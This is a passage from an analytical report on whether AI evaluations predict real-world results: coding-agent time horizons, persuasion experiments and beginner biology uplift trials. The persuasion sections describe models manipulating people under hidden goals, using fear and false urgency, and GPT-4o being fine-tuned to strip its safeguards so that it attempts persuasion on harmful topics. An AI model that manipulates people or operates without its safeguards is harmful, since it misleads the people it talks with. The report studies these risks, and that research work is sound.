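The share of patches that maintainers would accept also rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, though METR was less sure of this. Maintainers could be accepting a smaller proportion of the patches that pass, but the same pattern could appear if that proportion stayed constant. If they always accept half, a 30-point rise in test scores, from 40% to 70%, raises the share of accepted patches by only 15 points, from 20% to 35%.

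However, cutting success rates by a constant proportion doesn't cut time horizons by a constant proportion. A model that loses half of its passes at every task length can never reach a 50% success rate, so it has no 50% time horizon. The claim that test scores overstate real ability "by a constant amount" is therefore ambiguous without a unit, such as success rate or time horizon.

### The trial with experienced developers

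Reviewing a model's patches doesn't measure how much the model helps a person who uses it. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools, which mostly ran Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

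This result is compatible with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of nearly an hour, because the time horizon compares a model working alone with a person who is new to the code. The developers in the trial already knew the code, and they had to write prompts, wait for the model and check its output.

METR no longer finds a slowdown with more recent models. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, it concluded from new data that these models materially speed developers up. It also called its own trial design unreliable, because some developers refused to take part, or kept tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to speed up the work. The missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI helps most, so the raw data understate the gain.

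Many developers had also started running several agents at once. If a developer supervises three agents for two hours and finishes three tasks, each task took two hours by the clock but only 40 minutes of the developer's time. The trial and its follow-up therefore show a change from slower to faster work, but nobody can use them to calculate a growth rate to compare with the growth in horizons.

### How OpenAI measured its own research tasks

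As a substitute for such trials, METR has been exploring the use of software to analyse transcripts of coding agents at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar, large-scale analysis, which used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks the company's researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome, left out those with uncertain results, and dropped any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

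On 18 November the company followed this with a second report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which gave these estimates of how often agents finished a task on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The November figures don't continue the September series. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI had updated its methodology, and the new rates count only success without human intervention. This condition matters a good deal because over half of the successful tasks in the longer band in September involved at least one intervention. It also somewhat understates what the agents can do alone, since a researcher may step in to save time when the agent would have succeeded without help.

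Other features of the September method would inflate its results. Leaving out uncertain outcomes favours work that is easy to check, which is also the main complaint about benchmarks. The classifier can also count flawed work as successful, as automatic tests do with patches. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can contain errors that take people substantial effort to correct.

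Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for inference and serving (the systems that run a finished model for its users). TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The Russian news item *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 29% for building environments to train and test models.

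With differences this large, a change in what researchers delegate could shift the overall success rate by itself. Suppose they delegated only two kinds of task, and agents consistently succeeded at 79% of one and 25% of the other. If the easier kind grew from none of the work to 39% of it, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers may have changed what they assign, so the figures don't measure capability alone.

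The change in tasks could equally have hidden some progress. In September OpenAI wrote that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level work and longer tasks. If they also delegated harder tasks within each time band, the agents improved by more than the table shows. OpenAI could separate the change in tasks from improvement in the agents by recalculating the October rate with the March mix of tasks.

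### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam argues from these data that horizons based on tests greatly exaggerate what models can do in real research, and that the exaggeration is growing. He estimates that the horizon for real tasks at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The horizons he would expect from test scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

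Multiplying out gives expected horizons of about 8.8 hours and 6.2 hours. METR didn't measure either one; Naam inferred them from Epoch's capabilities index, using the rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The gaps would be 15-fold and 27-fold if measured against that figure. This comparison understates the gaps if the newer models are better than Mythos, but it shows that part of the gap depends on extrapolating beyond anything METR has measured.

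Naam uses an 80% success rate on both sides of the comparison. Mixing success rates would alone make a difference of almost 11 times for Claude Opus 4.5, since its 80% horizon is only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Using 80% makes the numbers small, but an agent with a 16-minute horizon can still be very useful. When OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, their median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

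Ambiguous tasks are a more serious problem at 80%. Some requests are too vague for anyone to fulfil, or fail because a tool is broken. Take the hypothetical model from the discussion of METR's method, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a slope of 0.6 and an 80% horizon of 71 minutes. Now suppose that 10% of tasks at every length are hopeless. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model must succeed on 89% of the others, which means odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Its 80% horizon becomes:

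720 × (1/8)^(1/0.6) ≈ 22 minutes

The model's 50% horizon falls much less, to a little over eight hours. If 15% of tasks were impossible, its 80% horizon would be about seven minutes, and at 20% it would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was. Testers try to remove impossible tasks from a suite, but researchers still encounter them in their work.

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But he mentions adjusting only OpenAI's figure, so Google's nine minutes may still reflect the full effect of these flaws.

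The difference in human baselines probably explains more of the gap than anything else. METR timed people who were new to the code, and people who know it can be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate that Naam cites. He objects that his gaps are "not a mere ten-fold", but these factors multiply, so a tenfold difference in baseline would reduce the 33-fold gap to 3.3-fold and the 41-fold gap to 4.1-fold.

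The size of this correction depends on whose time OpenAI estimated. If the estimate was for a researcher who knows the project, dividing by about ten is fair. If it was for a competent engineer starting fresh, the two measures are already similar and most of the gap remains. OpenAI's September description, "the estimated time a human would take", fits either reading. Timing both kinds of people on a sample of the tasks would settle the question.

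The way researchers choose tasks for agents could raise or lower the measured success rate. They presumably hold back work they expect an agent to get wrong, which raises the rate and hides part of the gap. But more than two-thirds of them ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and someone with spare agents loses little by giving one a task it will probably fail.

Naam is right that nobody should read a horizon of many hours as the length of a real research task that an agent can reliably finish. The figures of 33 and 41 are much less secure, because they combine at least three things: a difference in yardstick, an extrapolation, and a real loss of performance on messier work. Only the loss of performance is a failure of the tests to predict work outside them.

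### Whether the growth rates disagree too

A large gap in levels would do little harm to forecasts if it stayed the same size, but Naam argues that it doesn't. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Google has published data for only one period, so its figures can't show growth.

OpenAI's two time bands allow a rough check. Treat the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, and put METR's curve through the two success rates for each month. In October the log-odds of success fell from −0.16 to −0.62 as the task length doubled, which gives a slope of 0.46/0.69, or 0.66. In March the slope was 1.0. The implied horizons are:

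| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, the length of task that agents can complete grew almost as fast on real tasks as on the tests, but at 80% it hardly grew on real tasks. The agents became much better at long tasks, but the curve of success rate against task length also became flatter, so on this calculation they gained little reliability on short ones.

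The 80% row is the weaker of the two because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Its October value matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since only his figure includes an upward adjustment. Still, this calculation is consistent with the slow growth he finds at 80%.

OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the rule that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, horizons would double every 3.7 months and grow 3.8-fold between March and October. On the real tasks in the table, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold and the 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold. The gap between tests and real tasks therefore widened by a factor of about 1.4 at the 50% success rate and 2.9 at the 80% rate. A change in what researchers delegate could easily explain the smaller factor. The larger one is harder to dismiss,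 although a growing share of vague requests would have this effect, because such requests lower the 80% horizon most.

### Tasks that need judgement

OpenAI's method worked only for tasks with an outcome to check. METR addressed the harder cases with the judgement tasks in the November report by Kinniment and colleagues. In one new task, models designed evaluations for AI models, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

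The first result is striking because a model that automated AI research would have to design evaluations. How much a zero means depends on how many human proposals the same staff would accept, since people also propose many weak tests. A zero also can't show whether models are improving at the task.

Better evidence comes from tasks on which models partly succeed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had an AI model write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. Researchers who disagreed discussed their reasons and could revise their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which researchers strongly preferred one over the other. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

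Guessing would give 50%, so the model was 10 points above chance and people were 27 points above. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval for the model runs from about 50% to 70%, so the data barely show that it was better than guessing.

The weakness doesn't extend to everything that lacks an automatic check. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also mention a much more optimistic analysis, which found that models' ability to direct their own research had doubled every three months since December 2025 and passed an expert baseline. So "research taste" may be as loose a label as "autonomy", and two tests of it can disagree for the same reasons.

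### A constant discount or a widening gap

The choice of human baseline is the clearest candidate for a discount that stays constant as models improve. If people who know a project are always about ten times as fast as newcomers, every time horizon is about ten times too long for their work, but the doubling time is unaffected. A constant discount is also consistent with METR's earlier finding that models improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of its task suite, with the five-month doubling time of OpenAI's internal 50% horizon, and with the maintainers' verdicts.

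The flat 80% horizon and the pattern of recent progress both suggest a widening gap. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes three measures on which progress sped up, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI saw no speed-up on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, where models had no outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If training improves models faster at checkable work than at other work, scores on a suite of checkable tasks will become a worse guide to performance in the jobs the suite is meant to represent.

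The Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises the more radical objection that if benchmark scores can only rank models, equal gains in score needn't be equal gains in ability, and there is no fact about whether the gap is constant. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons in percentage points, such as the ten points a year in the merge study. The objection is weaker against horizons, because both sides of that comparison are measured in hours of human work, which are a real quantity even if each doubling isn't an equal step in difficulty.

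A constant 33-fold discount equals about five doublings. If horizons double every four months, the horizon on real research tasks would reach any given length about 20 months after the horizon on tests did. If the internal 80% horizon instead kept doubling only every 19 months, it would take about eight years to reach the level that Naam infers from today's test scores. A developer deciding when agents could do research without supervision cares more about the 80% figure than the 50% one, but the 80% figure currently has the least public data.

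## Whether persuasion tests agree with one another and with real persuasion

Persuasion, like autonomy, is easier to test on real cases than most dangerous capabilities are. Researchers can safely ask a model to change people's minds about a government policy or get them to give a pound to charity, and they have now done so with tens of thousands of people. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on persuasion "weakly plausible", but they had much less of it to assess.

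### What each test counts as success

Some tests that developers use have no human target. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) describe two from OpenAI: MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to get another to say a keyword, and MakeMePay, in which it tries to get a donation. They object that such games are artificial and assume that a model reacts as a person would. Their own Attempt to Persuade Eval also uses a simulated target, but it scores only whether a model tries to persuade. Its 600 topics range from harmless facts to mass murder.

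Other researchers test persuasion on human participants. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) measured how far opinions moved after a conversation or a single message. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026) asked people to sign real petitions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026) looked for changes in both belief and behaviour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) ran the largest contest between AI and skilled people.

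| Test | Target | What counts as success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | UK adults | Agreement with a policy moves the intended way on a 0–100 scale | People who had no persuasive conversation |
| Conversation | UK adults | The same | The same |
| MakeMeSay | Another model | The target says the keyword | Other models |
| MakeMePay | Another model | The target donates money | Other models |
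| ChangeMyView (OpenAI) | Human raters | Raters find the model's argument persuasive | Replies that people wrote on Reddit |
| Google DeepMind's 2024 tasks | Paid participants | Depends on the task: for example, the person clicks a link, gives up part of a payment or accepts a false answer | Other Gemini models |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval | A model playing a sceptical user | The model tries, whether or not it succeeds | Other models |
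| Petition test | UK adults | The person signs with a name and email address | People who had a neutral chat with an AI |
| Donation test | Paid participants | The person gives away more of a £1 bonus | People who had a neutral chat, and professional canvassers |
| Harmful manipulation studies | People in the UK, the US and India | A view strengthens or flips, or the person commits to an action | People who read information cards |

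A model could do well on some of these and badly on others without contradiction. The Attempt to Persuade Eval, for instance, mostly measures safeguards. GPT-4o tried to persuade on 48% to 91% of the topics in five very harmful categories. After Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards, it tried on 93% to 100%. The fine-tuning didn't necessarily make the model better at arguing, so a low score on this test can't rule out that a model could persuade people if someone removed its safeguards.

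### Size, training and prompts

If persuasiveness rose with general capability, a developer could predict it from a model's size or its position on an index like Epoch's. Earlier work on single political messages had found that persuasiveness increased less and less as models got larger. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether conversation showed the same pattern. They had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

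Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 percentage points to the change in opinion (95% interval: 1.1 to 2.1). This is also a form of diminishing returns, since each further gain of 1.6 points takes ten times as much compute as the last. The relationship was clearest among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that developers had trained with their own methods, the estimate was 0.3 points (interval: −1.2 to 1.9).

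Differences in later training could easily outweigh differences in model size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. Based on the general trend, a model would need about 160 times as much compute to gain that much. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much bigger.

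Hackenburg and colleagues then trained a reward model, a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would change the listener's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. A small version of Llama went from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or slightly exceeded the August version of GPT-4o. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the listener added less than half a point.

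A developer therefore can't safely clear a new model on persuasion just because it is smaller or less capable overall than one already in use, since someone could train the smaller model to persuade. A test with an ordinary prompt would also miss much of the persuasive effect a determined user could get. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition they tested.

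### When another model plays the target

Tests with simulated targets have an additional problem, because the target is part of the test and newer models may be harder or easier to persuade. Suppose two persuaders play a game like MakeMePay against two targets, with these invented success rates:

| | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Old persuader | 40% | 20% |
| New persuader | 70% | 40% |

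The new persuader is much better against either target. But a tester who upgraded the persuader and the target together would see 40% both times and conclude that nothing had changed. If the new target were more gullible than the old one, the tester would overestimate the persuader's progress.

Kowal and colleagues checked how much their results depended on which model played the user being persuaded. On 100 very harmful topics, GPT-4o attempted persuasion 64% of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 71% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Refusals fell from 28% to 19%. Some of this change may be chance, since the paper elsewhere reports a 59% attempt rate for what appears to be the same test with GPT-4o as the user. The results also depended on which model judged the conversations. With Gemini as the user, the measured rate of attempts ranged from 57% to 74% across five judging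 models.

Kowal and colleagues' main conclusion is robust to these changes, as they say, because every judge found that GPT-4o attempted persuasion on most of the topics. But the test could not reliably show whether one generation of models was ten points more willing to attempt persuasion than the last. These figures also cover only the model's first reply, when the target has said very little. The choice of target could have a much larger effect in a game that ends when the target gives in.

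Keeping one target for years would remove this source of drift, but testers would have to preserve the exact version. OpenAI used GPT-4o as the target when it tested GPT-4.5, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money*, apparently a copy of a press report. The name "GPT-4o" covers several versions. Two of them differed by 3.5 points as persuaders, and nobody has shown that they were equally easy to persuade.

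GPT-4.5 did very well in MakeMePay. When tested on people, it was more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o but less persuasive than the March 2025 version, which came out after OpenAI's test. These results are consistent with each other, but they cover too few models to show that the two kinds of test generally agree. It would be more informative to run MakeMePay on all the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested on people and compare the rankings.

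The persuader may also behave differently with simulated people than with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in Gemini 3 Pro's messages. The model used them more often with simulated participants, probably because simulated and real participants behave differently in conversation.

Persuasion results also depend on the audience. Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries on every outcome they measured, and India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. An audience may become more or less receptive as it gets used to AI. Researchers could check for this by showing each new group of participants some messages from an earlier study. If those messages had a different effect, the audience would probably have changed.

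### Changed minds and changed behaviour

Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions, although the usual worry is what persuaded people will do. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 14,779 UK adults and had models argue for one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

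The conditions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. With only 15 points, the 95% interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.5 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The strategies also differed fairly little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

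The results for individual strategies are better evidence that the measures differ. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures (16.2 points). Letting the model combine all the techniques was the best way to get signatures (23.7 points). Opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did, so a test of opinions would miss a model that was good at getting sympathisers to act.

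Akbulut and colleagues found a similar split between belief and behaviour. They assigned 10,101 people to talk with Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards about public policy, investments or food supplements. They gave the model a hidden goal and, in one condition, explicit instructions to manipulate. Talking with the model rather than reading the cards made a significant difference to both measures of belief in all three subjects, but to only two of the six measures of behaviour.

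Success in one subject didn't predict success in another. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. On health, people who talked with the version that had no instructions to manipulate were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. A model's score depends on the cards it is compared with, so part of this result may be due to the health cards, which took the form of reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive.

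The frequency of manipulative messages didn't predict success either. The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its policy messages when told to manipulate and 8.8% when not, yet it was about equally effective on policy either way. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief, and attacks on an out-group with more. These last results are only correlations, and a model might use guilt because the person is already resisting.

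### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues first published their study of a contest between AI and skilled persuaders in June 2026 and have since revised it. The study covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were paid to take part and didn't know whether their partner was human. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the policy issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

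| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 workers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness wasn't statistically significant. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the average for AI.

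Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate ones.

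Whether speed should count as part of persuasive ability depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. A developer worried about political campaigns should test the model at full speed, because campaigns would use it that way. A researcher who wants to know whether models understand people better than debaters do should look at the slowed version, which had no advantage. The rules of the test also affected the size of the gap, because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, both of which they might do in a real campaign.

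We can't easily tell from these results how much models have improved. With the same fact-heavy strategy, AI moved opinions by about 13 points in this study and 10.6 in the 2025 study. But this study used issues the debaters had picked, and its conversations lasted longer. Both studies used GPT-4o as a persuader, so its scores could help us compare the two sets of results if the versions match.

The final experiment was closer to real persuasion. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children over seven years. After each conversation, the participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

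The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain than the ratio. The interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference stayed at 14.7 pence, the AI would be about 11 times as effective as the canvassers if their effect were 1.5 pence, and 2.3 times as effective if it were 11.6 pence. The ratio was nearly three in an earlier version of the paper.

This experiment also qualifies the finding that effects on opinions and behaviour aren't correlated, because AI beat the canvassers on both. A test of opinions may therefore be good enough to compare AI with people but still predict poorly which prompt or model will get people to act. For the donations, the researchers told the model to explain what each gift would achieve rather than relying on the strategy that worked for opinions.

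### How long the effects last and how far they reach

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4, leaving the AI only 1.5 points ahead. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

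Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. This matters less to a fundraiser, who already has the first donation, than to a political party, which needs a change of mind to last until the vote. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the study didn't test them.

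The number of people a campaign reaches may limit its real influence more than how persuasive it is. Suppose a campaign contacts a million people, and 1% agree to a long chat that moves their opinion by 13 points. The average shift across the million is 0.13 points. Now suppose 10% instead read a short message that moves them by 7 points, roughly the effect of GPT-4o's single messages in the 2025 study. The average shift is then 0.7 points, about five times as large, even though the message persuades each reader less. Persuasion tests start after someone has agreed to listen, and in these experiments the researchers paid people to do so.

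The experiments also leave out voice, face-to-face contact and existing relationships. A canvasser may be more persuasive on a doorstep than in a chat window, and a friend may be more persuasive than a canvasser in either setting. Participants who give up part of a £1 bonus are making a real choice, but they lose far less than someone who hands their savings to a fraudster.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's opposite decisions

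In February 2025, persuasion was still one of four risks that could stop OpenAI from releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) rated the model medium on persuasion and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low on hacking and autonomy. OpenAI's web summary, *GPT-4.5 system card*, states that the company could deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place.

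Two months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks in this way. It said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework because it was concerned that people could misuse models to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings.

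OpenAI's persuasion category and Google DeepMind's manipulation category have different definitions. Kowatek quotes OpenAI as defining persuasion by whether a model's content convinces people to change their beliefs or act, which covers honest argument as well as trickery. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as the part of persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. They count the attempt as a harm even when it fails, and they note that regulators are mainly interested in manipulation. A model that won debates with accurate facts could score very high for persuasion as OpenAI defines it and zero for manipulation as Google DeepMind defines it.

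The tests overlap more than the definitions do. Akbulut and colleagues counted any change in belief or behaviour as success, and they call this measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments could have caused the change. Only their count of manipulative cues is specific to manipulation. Their definition of manipulation covers misrepresenting information, but the eight cues they count include only false promises, not invented statistics. This is a serious gap in content validity, because participants in the contest with debaters could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

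So the companies disagree partly about what to measure and partly about which policies should address the risk. Better tests could help settle what to measure, but they would help less with the policy question. A company that tracks the risk also has to set a threshold, and it can't tell from a 13-point change in opinion or an extra 15 pence for charity where severe harm would begin.

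## Whether biology and hacking tests predict hands-on results

Researchers can't safely ask a model to help someone make a dangerous virus or break into a hospital's computers. Instead, they have beginners attempt similar laboratory procedures and have models attack simulated company networks. The results can show whether the simpler tests that developers have long relied on predict performance on these more realistic tasks.

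### What written biology tests measure

AI developers often cite the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes as a test of practical help with troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must pick out all the true ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, so scores are low even for specialists. In 2025 the test's creators reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for expert virologists.

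Models compare differently with experts on other written tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, one of the groups behind the VCT, with an average human score of 40%. A model that scored 40% would only match the human average on that set but would nearly double the experts' score on the VCT. OpenAI also tested troubleshooting by asking models to find the mistake in a published laboratory protocol and explain in their own words how to fix it. Every model it tested, including o3, which outscored experts on the VCT's troubleshooting questions, scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates (42%).

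None of these tests involves laboratory work, so they can't show whether a person could carry out the advice, notice when it was wrong, or know what to ask next. The questions also come from experts and use technical terms, while a beginner may not know how to describe the problem.

### The laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this gap directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the laboratory trial that the CSIS explainer cites. Their 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.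 The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was success on all three central tasks. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models having greatly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

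The trial was too small for such a hard procedure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the task of growing and maintaining cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days earlier. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that access to AI would multiply a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with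 a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

This interval includes both no effect and a doubling. It gives little support to claims that the 2025 models made beginners many times more likely to succeed at each task. However, the researchers chose this analysis after the fact, and the trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials.

The trial is also weak evidence about later models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that many participants failed before they reached the steps that required manual skill, and better models might help with those failures. Part of the result may still be due to text being unable to teach manual skill, which better models would do little to change. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

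They looked at how people chose the materials and method for one of the tasks, a step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but their notebooks showed that many had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implied.

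If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people careful enough to choose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models often gave the wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This is a good reason to expect a larger benefit from newer models, but it doesn't measure that benefit.

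### Beginners at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested beginners with much the same generation of models, but on written and programming problems rather than laboratory work. Participants had up to 13 hours for each problem. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds.

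| Task | Internet only | With models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | Hong and colleagues |
| All three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Hong and colleagues |

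Beginners with models scored higher on the VCT than experts who had only the internet (22.2%). The long design problem was the exception. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that problem, which they suspect removed the models' main advantage, finding the relevant knowledge. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

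Odds allow a fairer comparison of these gains than ratios of percentages, because a success rate of 55% can't rise fivefold. Models multiplied the odds of success by about 7 on the VCT and by about 1.8 for growing cells. The written test therefore greatly overstated the help beginners got in the laboratory, though other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap. Ten people did the written problems, alternately with and without models, and they were a different kind of group from the mostly undergraduate one in the laboratory.

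Models working alone often beat beginners using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while people with models scored 25.3%. A developer who tests only the model can therefore overestimate how well an untrained person would do with it, at least until people learn to use models better.

### Help for beginners and help for experts

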